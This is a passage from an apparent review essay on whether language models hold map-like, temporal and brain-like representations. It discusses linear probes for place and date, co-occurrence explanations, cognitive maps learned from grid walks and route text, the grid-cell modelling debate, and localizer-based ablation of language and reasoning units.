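The language models were much less accurate within countries. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation between predicted and true coordinates within a country was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the correct country raised the R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Barenholtz concludes that the transformer's advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

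The choice of R² makes part of this conclusion inevitable. About 96% of the variation in coordinates is between countries, so an improvement in R² from 0.5 to 0.88 has to come mainly from locating countries more accurately, however well a model orders the places within them. This is even more true of dates. The historical figures died over a span of nearly 2,800 years, so a model that only put each of them in the right century would still have an excellent R². Llama-2's median error was 95 years, compared with 175 for GloVe.

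#### Static vectors for particular places

Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap, because they can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore added a second comparison, Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector of its own. The vector depends on the words around links to the article and on which articles it is linked with. For the roughly 6,000 held-out places that have such a vector, the results were:

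| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The static vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R² and close most of the gap to Llama-2. For year of death they score 0.80, which is indistinguishable from Llama-2's 0.82. They have two advantages over the language models, because each name has already been matched to the place it refers to and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the names. Barenholtz presents them as proof of what fixed associations can achieve once the place is known, not as a fair competitor.

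The static vectors compare much worse on median error than on R². Pythia has practically the same R² as the best static vectors but half their median error, and Llama-2's median error is less than a third of theirs. R² squares the errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can outweigh many good predictions.

Another of Barenholtz's analyses also favours the language models, because it shows that Llama-2 contains more geography within countries than the main result suggests. He removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. This probe had an R² of only about 0.01 for the world as a whole. But within countries, its predictions for Llama-2 had correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe presumably uses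 most of its weights to separate countries and so misses some of the finer layout. When he also removed what the activations shared with averaged word vectors, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so simple averages of word vectors don't account for most of the geography within countries.

#### Leaving out a continent

When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every representation did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The longitude result is weaker evidence against a map than it appears, because a linear probe would fail on longitude even if the map were perfect.

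A linear probe could misplace the Americas even if the model represented each place as a point on a globe, with three exact coordinates. A probe trained only on the half of the globe east of Greenwich would learn that longitude increases along the axis from the Greenwich side to the Pacific side. New York is slightly on the Greenwich side of that axis's midpoint, so the probe would place it at about 75° east, roughly 150° from its true longitude of 74° west. The real probes had median errors of 142° to 153° when placing the Americas, so these errors don't show that the models lack a globe. Latitude doesn't have this problem, because it increases steadily along the axis from pole to pole. The poor latitude score is better evidence that the probes were not reading a single worldwide scale.

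The language models did slightly better when each of five periods of history was held out in turn. The R² for year of death was small, at 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but it was negative for all the static vectors.

#### Emotion, pain and political speeches

Besides the emotion stories described earlier, Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on Reddit comments and on sentences about pain. The vectors recognised emotions in the comments almost as well after he removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym. They also separated the pain sentences from matched controls with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the 25 language models in the original study.

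Other reports of decoded time and place need the same comparison. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) build a time axis from a few early and late texts and use it to order US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. They take the result as further support for Gurnee and Tegmark. But speeches from 1990 and 2015 also differ in vocabulary, so averaged word vectors might put them in order too.

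### Why word counts contain circles, timelines and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use how often pairs of words occur near each other to derive an explanation for why word associations contain coordinates, as in the static results.

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear within a few words of each other. The theory uses a score that is approximately

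Mᵢⱼ = log( Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) )

The score is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Common methods for learning static embeddings fit the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors is close to their score.

The central assumption is that, for words such as months, the score depends only on how far apart they are, so January and February have the same score as June and July. Karkada and colleagues checked this in English Wikipedia and found that it holds well for months and years, and that scores fall roughly exponentially with distance.

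#### An example with four months

Take four months, three months apart, with invented scores:

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| April | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| July | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| October | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. Suppose the months have the values (1, 0, −1, 0), which form a wave with one peak and one trough per year. Multiplying each row by these values and adding up the results gives 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 for January, 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for April, −0.4 − 1.0 = −1.4 for July, and 0 for October. This is the original wave multiplied by 1.4. The same wave shifted by three months, (0, 1, 0, −1), is also multiplied by 1.4. A faster wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), is multiplied by only 0.2.

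A table's eigenvectors are the patterns that it only multiplies by a number, and those numbers are its eigenvalues. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues give the principal components, which are the main directions along which the word vectors vary. A fourth pattern has the same value for every month, so it doesn't help to tell the months apart. If we plot each month by its values on the two strongest waves, January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The months lie on a circle in calendar order, although no one gave the method that order.

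With all 12 months, each month has an angle θ on the circle, and the identity

cos(θ + δ) + cos(θ − δ) = 2 cos δ · cos θ

does the same work. Two months equally far from a given month, one before it and one after it, have the same score, and together they contribute a multiple of that month's own value. So a wave always comes back as a multiple of itself. The faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and add ripples to the circle.

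#### From months to years and places

Years don't wrap around, so the first and last don't have to be close together. The components are still waves, but the slowest now rises from one end of the period to the other, and the next rises and then falls. Plotting these two against each other gives an open curve.

This also explains why a linear probe can recover dates. A half-wave that rises from the first year to the last is close to a straight line. For evenly spread years, it would explain about 99% of the variation in the date by itself. A probe can add faster waves to correct the remaining error. The theory predicts that halving the squared error takes twice as many components for dates, but four times as many for places, because a map has two dimensions.

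Places are scattered unevenly, so the equations no longer have a simple solution. Karkada and colleagues instead calculated the components numerically for the 48 contiguous American states, assuming that the score for two states falls with the distance between their centres. The strongest components varied slowly across the country. They looked similar in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The comparison was by eye and left out Gemma's strongest component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

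For months and years, the predicted curves closely matched those from both Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma. The curve for years departs from the theory with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia's unusually heavy coverage of those periods makes some years less interchangeable than others.

The match with Gemma is weaker evidence about where its geometry came from, because the derivation requires only similarities that depend on distance. A model that had learned a perfect map by some other means would also have waves as its components if it represented nearby places as similar. Showing that co-occurrence produces the geometry in a language model would require changing the training text.

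#### Months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues did change the statistics for static embeddings. Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In the experiment itself, they overwrote the scores for pairs of months with zero, the value expected by chance, and left the rest of the 25,000-word table alone. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (They left May out of this analysis because it is also a common verb.)

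The circle survives because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. This yearly pattern extends across much of the table, so overwriting 144 entries hardly affects it. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the 12 months was enough to restore the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

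Deleting the actual sentences would have been a stricter test, because a sentence that mentions December and January may also mention skiing. Even so, the experiment rules out the simplest co-occurrence explanation, that the months form a circle only because writers mention neighbouring months together. Similarly, two towns that no text mentions together could still end up close to each other because both appear near the name of the same river or county.

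### Learning geography from text

A model can learn both word statistics and geography, because the statistics depend partly on where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted the two when they asked whether models learn superficial statistics or representations that reflect the real world. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the example of Loughborough and Market Harborough, two English towns whose Wikipedia pages both mention "market town" and "Leicester". A model that learns to predict these words will tend to represent the towns similarly, and Leicester appears on both pages because both towns are near it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) makes a similar suggestion about colour words, that "red" may occur more often with "orange" than with "green".

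People also learn much of their geography from language. Someone who has never been to Mongolia can know from a teacher or a book that it lies between Russia and China. A language model trained only on text has no other source, so tracing its geography to text can't show that the geography isn't real. Barenholtz makes the narrower claim that accurate decoding, even for held-out names, can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations.

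This reply weakens the map as evidence of human-like thought. If decodable coordinates are enough for a map, then averaged GloVe vectors also contain a blurred one, and few people would say that a list of word vectors understands where anything is. A language model would have to do something with the structure that the list can't. Barenholtz suggests testing places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbouring words would suggest. For example, a text could introduce an invented town with a French name and put it just north of Nairobi. If a probe fitted on ordinary places then put the town in Kenya, the name's usual associations could not explain the result, but the word "Nairobi" would still have to be ruled out as a shortcut.

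### Whether models use the coordinates

Few studies have intervened on decoded geography or dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B whose weights matched their probe's direction for release dates and that had a 0.77 correlation with those dates. They prompted the model with text saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and set the neuron to a range of values, which changed the predicted decade for all three. For comparison, they also varied nine other neurons in that layer. Three prompts are too few to show how general the effect is, but the result links the neuron to the model's answers about dates.

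In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested two older models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). They fitted probes for latitude and longitude, then altered the models' activations for a city so that the probes' reading moved closer to the city's true position or further from it. They then had the models complete sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of". The answers became more accurate when the reading moved closer to the true position and less accurate when it moved away.

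*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that pushing the activations away from the right location harmed performance much more than pushing them towards it improved it. Pushing activations almost anywhere unusual would be expected to harm performance, so the small improvement is better evidence that the models use a map, but it still doesn't show that they do. A probe can predict latitude from country labels, as in the formula above, and a push along the probe's direction might then strengthen the label "in Japan". That would help the model name the country without involving coordinates.

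Asking about something other than the country would separate these possibilities. If a model uses longitude itself, moving Madrid's representation east should change its answer to whether Madrid lies east or west of Paris, but not its answer to which country Madrid is in. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this type of experiment on objects in a described scene. The experiment moved an object's representation to a new position in a three-dimensional space found by probes, then tested whether the model gave the matching spatial relation. It did in 74% of 600 cases. All the attempts for "above", "below" and "left" worked, but only 5% of those for "behind" did, so the model seems to use only part of the decoded space.

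Even a clear success with longitude would show only that a model uses positions to answer questions about positions. Tolman's rats had to choose a path they had never taken, but none of these experiments asked a model to find a route.

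## Spatial maps learned from movement and route descriptions

Tolman inferred cognitive maps from the paths that rats chose. Neuroscientists later found cells in the rodent brain that respond to the animal's location, and researchers now compare artificial networks with these cells. They have also trained language models on walks and routes, where a map would help predict the text. Some studies have tested whether the model can find a route that was not in its training data.

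### Place cells and grid cells

A place cell fires when an animal is in one or a few separate parts of its surroundings. These cells are in the hippocampus, where researchers also found concept cells in people. When the animal moves to another familiar environment, the cells quickly switch to a different arrangement of locations. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which is connected to the hippocampus. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) describes how each grid cell fires at every corner of a triangular lattice that covers the floor. Grid cells form modules in which all cells share the same spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next.

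Neuroscientists credit grid cells with path integration, or tracking position by adding up one's own movements, as a person might do in the dark. A one-dimensional example shows how a repeating pattern helps. Suppose one module of grid cells repeats its firing pattern every 30 cm and another every 40 cm. An animal 70 cm from a wall is 10 cm into the first module's cycle and 30 cm into the second's, a combination that does not recur until 190 cm. A 20 cm step moves the animal 20 cm along both cycles from any starting point, so the brain could use the same update rule everywhere.

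*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories, argues that grid cells are the most efficient code for space that allows this kind of updating. Cells that fire at several random places would encode position more efficiently, but they would lack the shared rule. Nautilus' *Artificial neural nets grow brainlike navigation cells* describes another proposal, that an animal could use grid cells to calculate the direct route between two places. Place cells may help by using what the animal sees to correct the running estimate of its position.

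### Random walks and shortest paths

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to navigate 4×4 grids. Each used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and learned from a million examples. A walk through a grid reads like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef NORTH gh", where the two-letter names stand for squares. The names change with every example, so a model can't memorise where "cd" is and has to work out the layout from the moves.

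The "foraging" model learned to predict random walks of 120 steps. The shortest-path model received a walk that visited all 16 squares exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to output a shortest path between them. The hybrid was the shortest-path model trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in place of the walk through all 16 squares.

| Model | On 4×4 grids | On 5×5 grids | Layers that need the earlier direction words |
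|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | over 96% valid next steps, after 30 steps of context | 98.3% valid next steps | up to about layer 8 |
| Shortest-path | 100% correct paths | 3.6% of edge-to-edge paths | all 12 |
| Hybrid | over 97% correct paths | 42.2% of paths on average | all 12 |

With only two or three steps of context, all of the foraging model's predictions were valid. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then recovered. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model starts by reversing the last move, which is always possible, and later switches to a map. The preference for reversing was largest in short walks, which fits this explanation. But even there it was only 0.114 in log-odds, making reversing about 12% more likely than a typical alternative. A preference this small could explain the perfect score only if the model always takes its top choice.

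#### Evidence for a map

The text never mentions coordinates, but linear probes recovered each square's coordinates from the foraging model's activations, with an R² of 0.15 at layer 1 and 0.93 at layer 8. The probe's directions for x and y were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.04, which the team takes as a sign of a Cartesian coordinate system. The angle is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, typically have a cosine of about that size.

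In the last two layers, the activations grouped squares by the moves they allow. The four central squares, for example, formed one cluster. This makes sense because these layers have to predict the next move. The shortest-path model gave nearly the same activations to squares that mirror each other across the grid's horizontal midline. The hybrid's activations formed only a noisy grid.

The main causal test used loops, which are walks that end where they began. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the next square must be "aa", although the walk had not gone from "dd" to "aa" before. The team set the activations of every direction word except the last to zero at the input to one layer, and repeated this for each layer. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the foraging model's accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards. For a step out and back,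 accuracy was already 100% at layer 2.

By layer 8, then, the model has already extracted the information it uses from the earlier directions. The probes found coordinates at the same depth. The ablation doesn't show what form the information takes, but together the two results make a good case for a map. The other models recovered only gradually as the ablation moved to later layers. That comparison is less secure because the team tested them on shortest paths instead of loops, and the difference in task could affect the curves.

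A second intervention tested how the foraging model takes a single step. The team took the output of the first attention block at a direction word in one walk and copied it into another walk with a different direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model moved in the copied direction from its current square. In 2.2%, it named the square from the original walk. The block's output therefore works mostly as a general instruction such as "go east", which later layers combine with the current position.

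#### Maps and planning

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration encourages maps, while training on goals encourages narrower methods. But the models also differed in what they were trained to predict. The foraging model learned from every step of its walks, whereas the other two learned only from the path that followed the walk. Training a model to predict both the walk and the path would help separate these explanations.

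The team also never tested whether the foraging model could plan a route to a goal. The model did infer links it had not yet crossed, which is part of what a cognitive map should support. The shortest-path model had to do this too, because a tour of all 16 squares uses only 15 of the grid's 24 links, and a shortest path often needs one of the others. The model still found a correct path every time. If planning is the only criterion, the evidence for a cognitive map on a 4×4 grid is stronger for the shortest-path model, although its accuracy was zero when the walk was not 16 squares long.

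### A city learned from descriptions

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, tested new routes on a larger scale. They built a simulated city, 100 km on each side, with roads every kilometre and 1,024 places labelled only with arbitrary identifiers. In the first stage, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the distance and compass direction between pairs of places. For pairs left out of training, its distance estimates were off by an average of 0.11% after training on 80% of the pairs and 2.63% after training on 40%.

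A model can work out how an unseen pair of places is related by combining descriptions of other pairs. If B is 3 km east of A and C is 4 km north of B, then C must be 5 km from A. To test whether the model had something like coordinates, the team fitted a small neural network as a probe. The probe located places it had not been fitted on with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km for the model before this training. The identifiers have no word associations from ordinary text that could explain the result, so in that respect the evidence is cleaner than the results for real cities.

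The second stage trained the model on shortest routes, written as directions such as "go north on r5 for 2 km". The team set aside 200 places and tested routes between them under two conditions. In the first, the training data contained routes between these places and others, but none between two of the 200. The model gave the exact shortest path 83.6% of the time. It can produce new routes, though it may be joining familiar pieces, since many of these routes probably share long stretches with training routes.

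In the second condition, the 200 places appeared in no routes, and the model had learned about them only from distances and directions. It never gave an exact shortest path, but its routes headed the right way. They started about 5 km and ended about 10 km from the correct places, whereas a model without the first stage was off by about 50 km at each end. The model could therefore use its layout for navigation to some extent, but not precisely enough to identify the right roads.

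Detours, the classic test of a cognitive map, went badly. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 routes that the model had right, forced a wrong move partway through, and let the model continue:

| Forced change | Next road correct | Average distance from the goal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 km |
| A different road | 12% | 27 km |
| A different distance along the road | 59% | 20 km |
| The opposite direction | 44% | 56 km |

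The model recovered better at turning points that were common in its training routes. Xia and colleagues conclude that its knowledge of the road network is fragmented. On ordinary routes, a probe could read the model's current position to within about 3 km at each step, but the roads are only 1 km apart. The position may be too coarse to determine which roads are available, in which case the model would depend on remembered sequences of turns. Decoding scores can be high even if the model's map fails when the traveller leaves a familiar route.

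### Scenes and grids in pretrained models

These models learned about space from specially written text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* examined Llama-3.2-3B without further training, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Besides the steering described earlier, the study tested whether directions in the activations add up, by adding the average activations for "above" and "right" and comparing the sum with the average for "diagonally above and to the right". After reducing the activations to a few dimensions, the study found the two 7° apart in a test limited to above, below, left and right, and 28° apart in one that also included "in front of" and "behind". In the full activations, they were 67° apart in both tests, so most of the agreement appears only after discarding most of the activation. The agreement might also come from the wording,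 since the diagonal descriptions contain the words "above" and "right" and static word embeddings might add up similarly. The study did not cover movement or routes.

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had Llama 3 models navigate to a goal in a 5×5 grid by choosing up, down, left or right. Every prompt gave the current positions of the model and the goal in one of six formats, which used coordinates, a grid drawn with characters, or prose. The 90-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 98% of trials with its best format. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 66% of trials with coordinates, but in at most 30% with drawings or prose.

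In Llama-3.1-8B, Martorell searched for units whose activations correlated with the walker's position. Within any one format, hundreds or thousands of units per layer correlated with particular squares, but none did so for the same square in all six formats, so Martorell found nothing like a place cell that was independent of the wording. However, 448 units tracked the horizontal position in every format, 258 tracked the vertical position, and 373 responded to whether the walker was at the border. Another 286 correlated with whether the chosen move led closer to the goal, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

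Silencing those 286 units hardly changed the success rate, which fell from 59% to 55%. Silencing the position units did not reduce it (62%). Other units may do the same job, but the result does not support the idea that the model uses these units to navigate. Martorell also silenced every unit that correlated with correct moves in one coordinate format. These were 59.7% of all units, and without them the model could no longer produce coherent actions.

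The walks themselves don't test for a cognitive map. The grid has no walls, so a model given both positions only has to compare two numbers and move to make them equal, without remembering a layout or finding a way around obstacles.

### A "hippocampal-like" band of layers

Some neuroscientists extend the idea of a cognitive map to the structure of a task. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies this non-spatial kind of map. In its task, a model sees a made-up word such as "baf" and answers "left" or "right". There are four words and two hidden contexts, and every correct answer in one context is wrong in the other. The context switches without warning. A learner that understands this structure can reverse all four answers after one mistake, while a learner that treats the words separately has to relearn each answer.

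Zeng and Wang ran 11 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, through 30 sessions each. They counted a session as showing inference if accuracy was better than chance on the next new word after the first mistake. People met this criterion far more often than the open models, and larger models met it more often than smaller ones. In the sessions that counted, accuracy on that word rose to over 90% for people and about 80% for the models, which Zeng and Wang present as a striking similarity. Much of that similarity is explained by how the sessions were selected. In a session with 12 switches, for example, at least 10 of the 12 answers must be right to beat chance at the usual threshold, so average accuracy in the selected sessions could hardly be below 80%.

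The comparison with the hippocampus concerns how activations are arranged. For each word s, take the difference between its average activations in the two contexts:

v(s) = h(s, context 2) − h(s, context 1)

If the model represents context separately from the word, these differences should be parallel for all four words. The parallelism score is the average cosine between them. A second measure is how well a probe trained to distinguish the contexts for two of the words does so for the other two. Courellis and colleagues reported in 2024 that activity in the human hippocampus takes on this type of arrangement when people make such inferences.

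In the top third of the models' layers, the probe's accuracy on new words was 92% in sessions with inference and 81% in sessions without, and the parallelism scores were 0.53 and 0.45. These differences were weaker or inconsistent in lower layers, so Zeng and Wang call the upper layers a "hippocampal-like functional band". The label is based on similar scores on the same measures rather than a direct comparison of activations with brain recordings. Larger models also tended to have a clearer context arrangement, so part of the difference may reflect model size if the sessions with inference came mostly from large models.

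Just before a new word appears, the human hippocampus shows an abstract code for context mainly in people who make the inference. In the models, however, a probe for context generalised across conditions almost as well in sessions without inference (about 90% accuracy) as in sessions with it (93%). Zeng and Wang point out that the prompt contains the whole history of the session, so the context may be easy to recover even if the model doesn't use it.

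They also tested whether the arrangement matters by training models to make the difference vectors parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. Applying this training only to the upper layers improved accuracy on the key trial by 21 percentage points, compared with a non-significant 5 points for the lower layers. This is much better evidence of a causal role than the correlations are. But the training requires knowing which trials belong to which context, so it may help simply by teaching the model to recognise the hidden contexts. A useful control would train models to tell the contexts apart without making the vectors parallel.

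### Spatial units in networks that never navigate

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, a study of image networks rather than language models, gives a strong reason for caution about units that look like place cells. The researchers moved a simulated agent around a virtual room and gave its view from each position to networks trained to recognise objects. By the standard criteria for brain cells, many units counted as place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, which respond when an animal faces a particular way. Networks with random weights also contained such units.

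This is probably because nearby positions give similar views. A unit that responds to a given visual pattern will be active in the part of the room where that pattern is visible, and will therefore meet the criteria for a place cell. The researchers could still decode the agent's location and heading after excluding all the units that looked spatial, so spatial information was not confined to those units. The networks did not have to navigate, so the experiment can't show whether an animal could find its way without its place cells.

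A similar problem could arise with language models, which receive text rather than views of a room. An attention block with random weights attends roughly equally to earlier tokens, so its output contains something like an average of the directions so far. If a walk contains more EAST than WEST, a probe might recover the displacement from that average alone. On the Manhattan routes mentioned earlier, a probe of a model with random weights reached an R² of about 0.5. The foraging model's low score at layer 1 suggests that simple averaging does not explain its map, but probing an untrained copy at layer 8 would test this more directly.

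### Whether navigation produces grid cells

The hexagonal pattern of grid cells is much more specific than a response to one area, so it should be harder to get by accident. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues report in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that the pattern develops when recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each time step, learn path integration. The networks' units, like neurons, could not have negative firing rates. If path integration is enough to produce the pattern, perhaps it is also why brains have grid cells.

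Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration to test this. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm in a square arena 2.2 m wide, but few contained even one unit with a grid-like pattern. The result depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks that reported coordinates did not develop grid cells, and neither did those that reported position through artificial place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. Grid-like units appeared when the target cells had a particular kind of profile, in which a ring of inhibition surrounds the central bump:

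f(d) = A exp(−d²/2σ₁²) − B exp(−d²/2σ₂²)

Here d is the distance from the cell's preferred place, and σ₂ is larger than σ₁. Any such profile is a sum of waves, and a simple bump consists mainly of the longest ones. Subtracting a wider bump removes those, so an intermediate wavelength becomes the strongest. The network's units can then form a pattern that repeats at about that wavelength. As expected, the spacing of the grids increased with the width of the target cells. The fields of real place cells vary in size and number and have no inhibitory ring, so Schaeffer and colleagues argue that modellers had built the grid pattern into the target.

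Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that grid cells appear exactly where their theory predicts. The critics repeated their objection in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). The two sides largely agree that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells, but disagree about whether the extra conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain. The critics also dispute that these conditions reliably produce grid cells. Of 1,086 networks with targets chosen to meet the conditions, only one had better grid scores than those produced by the special target used in earlier work. Two networks identical to it except for their random starting points did not.

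In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (May 2026), Wang, Morris and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units to predict a simulated animal's next sensations from noisy, incomplete sensory input and the animal's turns and speed. This training avoids the disputed target, because the network was given neither positions nor place-cell activity to reproduce. It developed 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. The place-like units appeared first, as place cells do in recordings from young rats.

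This weakens the claim that grid cells appear only when modellers put them in the training target, but the result still depends on the design. Each unit could only excite or only inhibit others, as most neurons do, and removing that rule cut the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. None appeared when the network could learn a constant offset for each unit. Across ten random starting points, the network consistently produced about 299 place-like units, but the number of grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19. Like the earlier networks, this one produced a single module instead of several. Grid-like units also appeared when the network received no information about its own movement, although it could still infer movement from changes in its sensory input.

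Recordings from rat pups raise a different problem for theories that explain grid cells by an animal's experience of navigation. The firing pattern of a grid-cell module repeats in two directions, so the joint activity of its cells traces out the surface of a doughnut. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports that this doughnut shape is present ten days after birth, before the pups open their eyes or start to explore. Evolution may still have favoured such a network because it helps with navigation. In that case, training an artificial network would be more like evolution than like a young rat's learning.

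## Separate units for language, reasoning and other minds

The parallels so far concern how brains and models represent particular things, such as people, numbers and places. Several groups have also asked whether models, like the human brain, use largely separate parts for abilities such as language, formal reasoning and thinking about other people.

### Localizers and double dissociations

Neuroscientists locate the brain region for an ability by comparing activity in two conditions that differ mainly in whether they use that ability, a procedure called a functional localizer. To find the language network, they scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words. Areas that only process letters respond about equally to both. The language areas, which respond more to sentences, lie mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere and respond weakly to arithmetic, music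 and computer code.

Researchers locate the multiple-demand network, which is active during arithmetic, logic and other demanding tasks, by contrasting hard problems with easy ones. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want, they contrast two kinds of story. In one, a character has a false belief, perhaps because someone moved an object while the character was away. In the other, a photograph or map is out of date. Both require the reader to distinguish how things were from how they are now, but only the false-belief stories require reasoning about what someone thinks.

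Brain damage can show whether an ability depends on an area, whereas a localizer shows only where activity differs. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to the language areas, who have severe difficulty with language but can mostly still do arithmetic, reason and understand other people's beliefs. This pattern alone could mean that language is just easier to disrupt. A double dissociation rules out that explanation. In a double dissociation, damage to area A impairs task 1 but spares task 2, while damage to area B does the reverse. If task 1 were just easier to disrupt, damage to area B should have impaired it too.

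Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention objections that the research on humans relies too heavily on brain scans and that the form of language may not be separable from its use.

### Units that prefer sentences to non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the language localizer on 18 models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every coordinate of the residual stream after every layer. For each coordinate they computed

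t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / standard error of the difference

and took the 1% with the highest values as the model's language units.

The team then set these units to zero in ten of the models, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it gave the usual ending when they silenced an equal number of random units. Silencing 0.125% of the units was enough to lower scores on three language benchmarks, with a standardised effect of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units.

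Hanna and colleagues doubt that this shows a language network. A few coordinates of the residual stream are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing these outliers imprecisely can ruin a model. Setting them to zero might therefore produce gibberish whatever they represent. Ranking units by t weakens this objection, because t divides by the variation in each unit's activations, so a unit doesn't rank highly just for being large. But a small random set would rarely contain an outlier, so random units are not a sufficient control. A better control would use units with activations as large as those of the language units.

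Sentences are also more familiar than non-words. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a similar problem for grammar units by replacing every word in its test sentences with a made-up one. Ablating the units for ordinary, phrase-based grammar still selectively reduced accuracy on these sentences, so at least some grammar units respond to more than familiar text.

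A news article from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of AlKhamissi's team works, compares the ablated models to people whose strokes severely impair language but leave their other abilities intact. The paper itself says this dissociation is not evident in language models. A model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails every task posed in words. In the article, AlKhamissi suggests using models that also process images, to see whether they could still identify objects or do mathematics without their language units.

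### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

The same team applied the human localizers for reasoning and theory of mind to ten models. Silencing the selected units did more damage than silencing random ones, and did so in the expected pattern, in only three models for reasoning and four for theory of mind.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up in 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared the effects of silencing the most responsive 1% of units, 15 random sets of units, and the least responsive units. Silencing the most responsive units did not reduce performance significantly more than either control on any of six benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, silencing the least responsive units reduced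 performance the most. On all three sets of theory-of-mind questions, silencing the units from the mathematics localizer affected performance more than silencing those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

The localizer used only ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories, which may have been too few for a language model. That is enough to find the relevant regions in a person, but many of a model's units could rank highly by chance.

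A more basic problem is that a model may process both kinds of story with the same mechanisms. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on one such task to general mechanisms for detecting divergence. If the model tracks an outdated belief in the same way as an outdated photograph, subtracting one condition from the other would exclude the units that track the belief.

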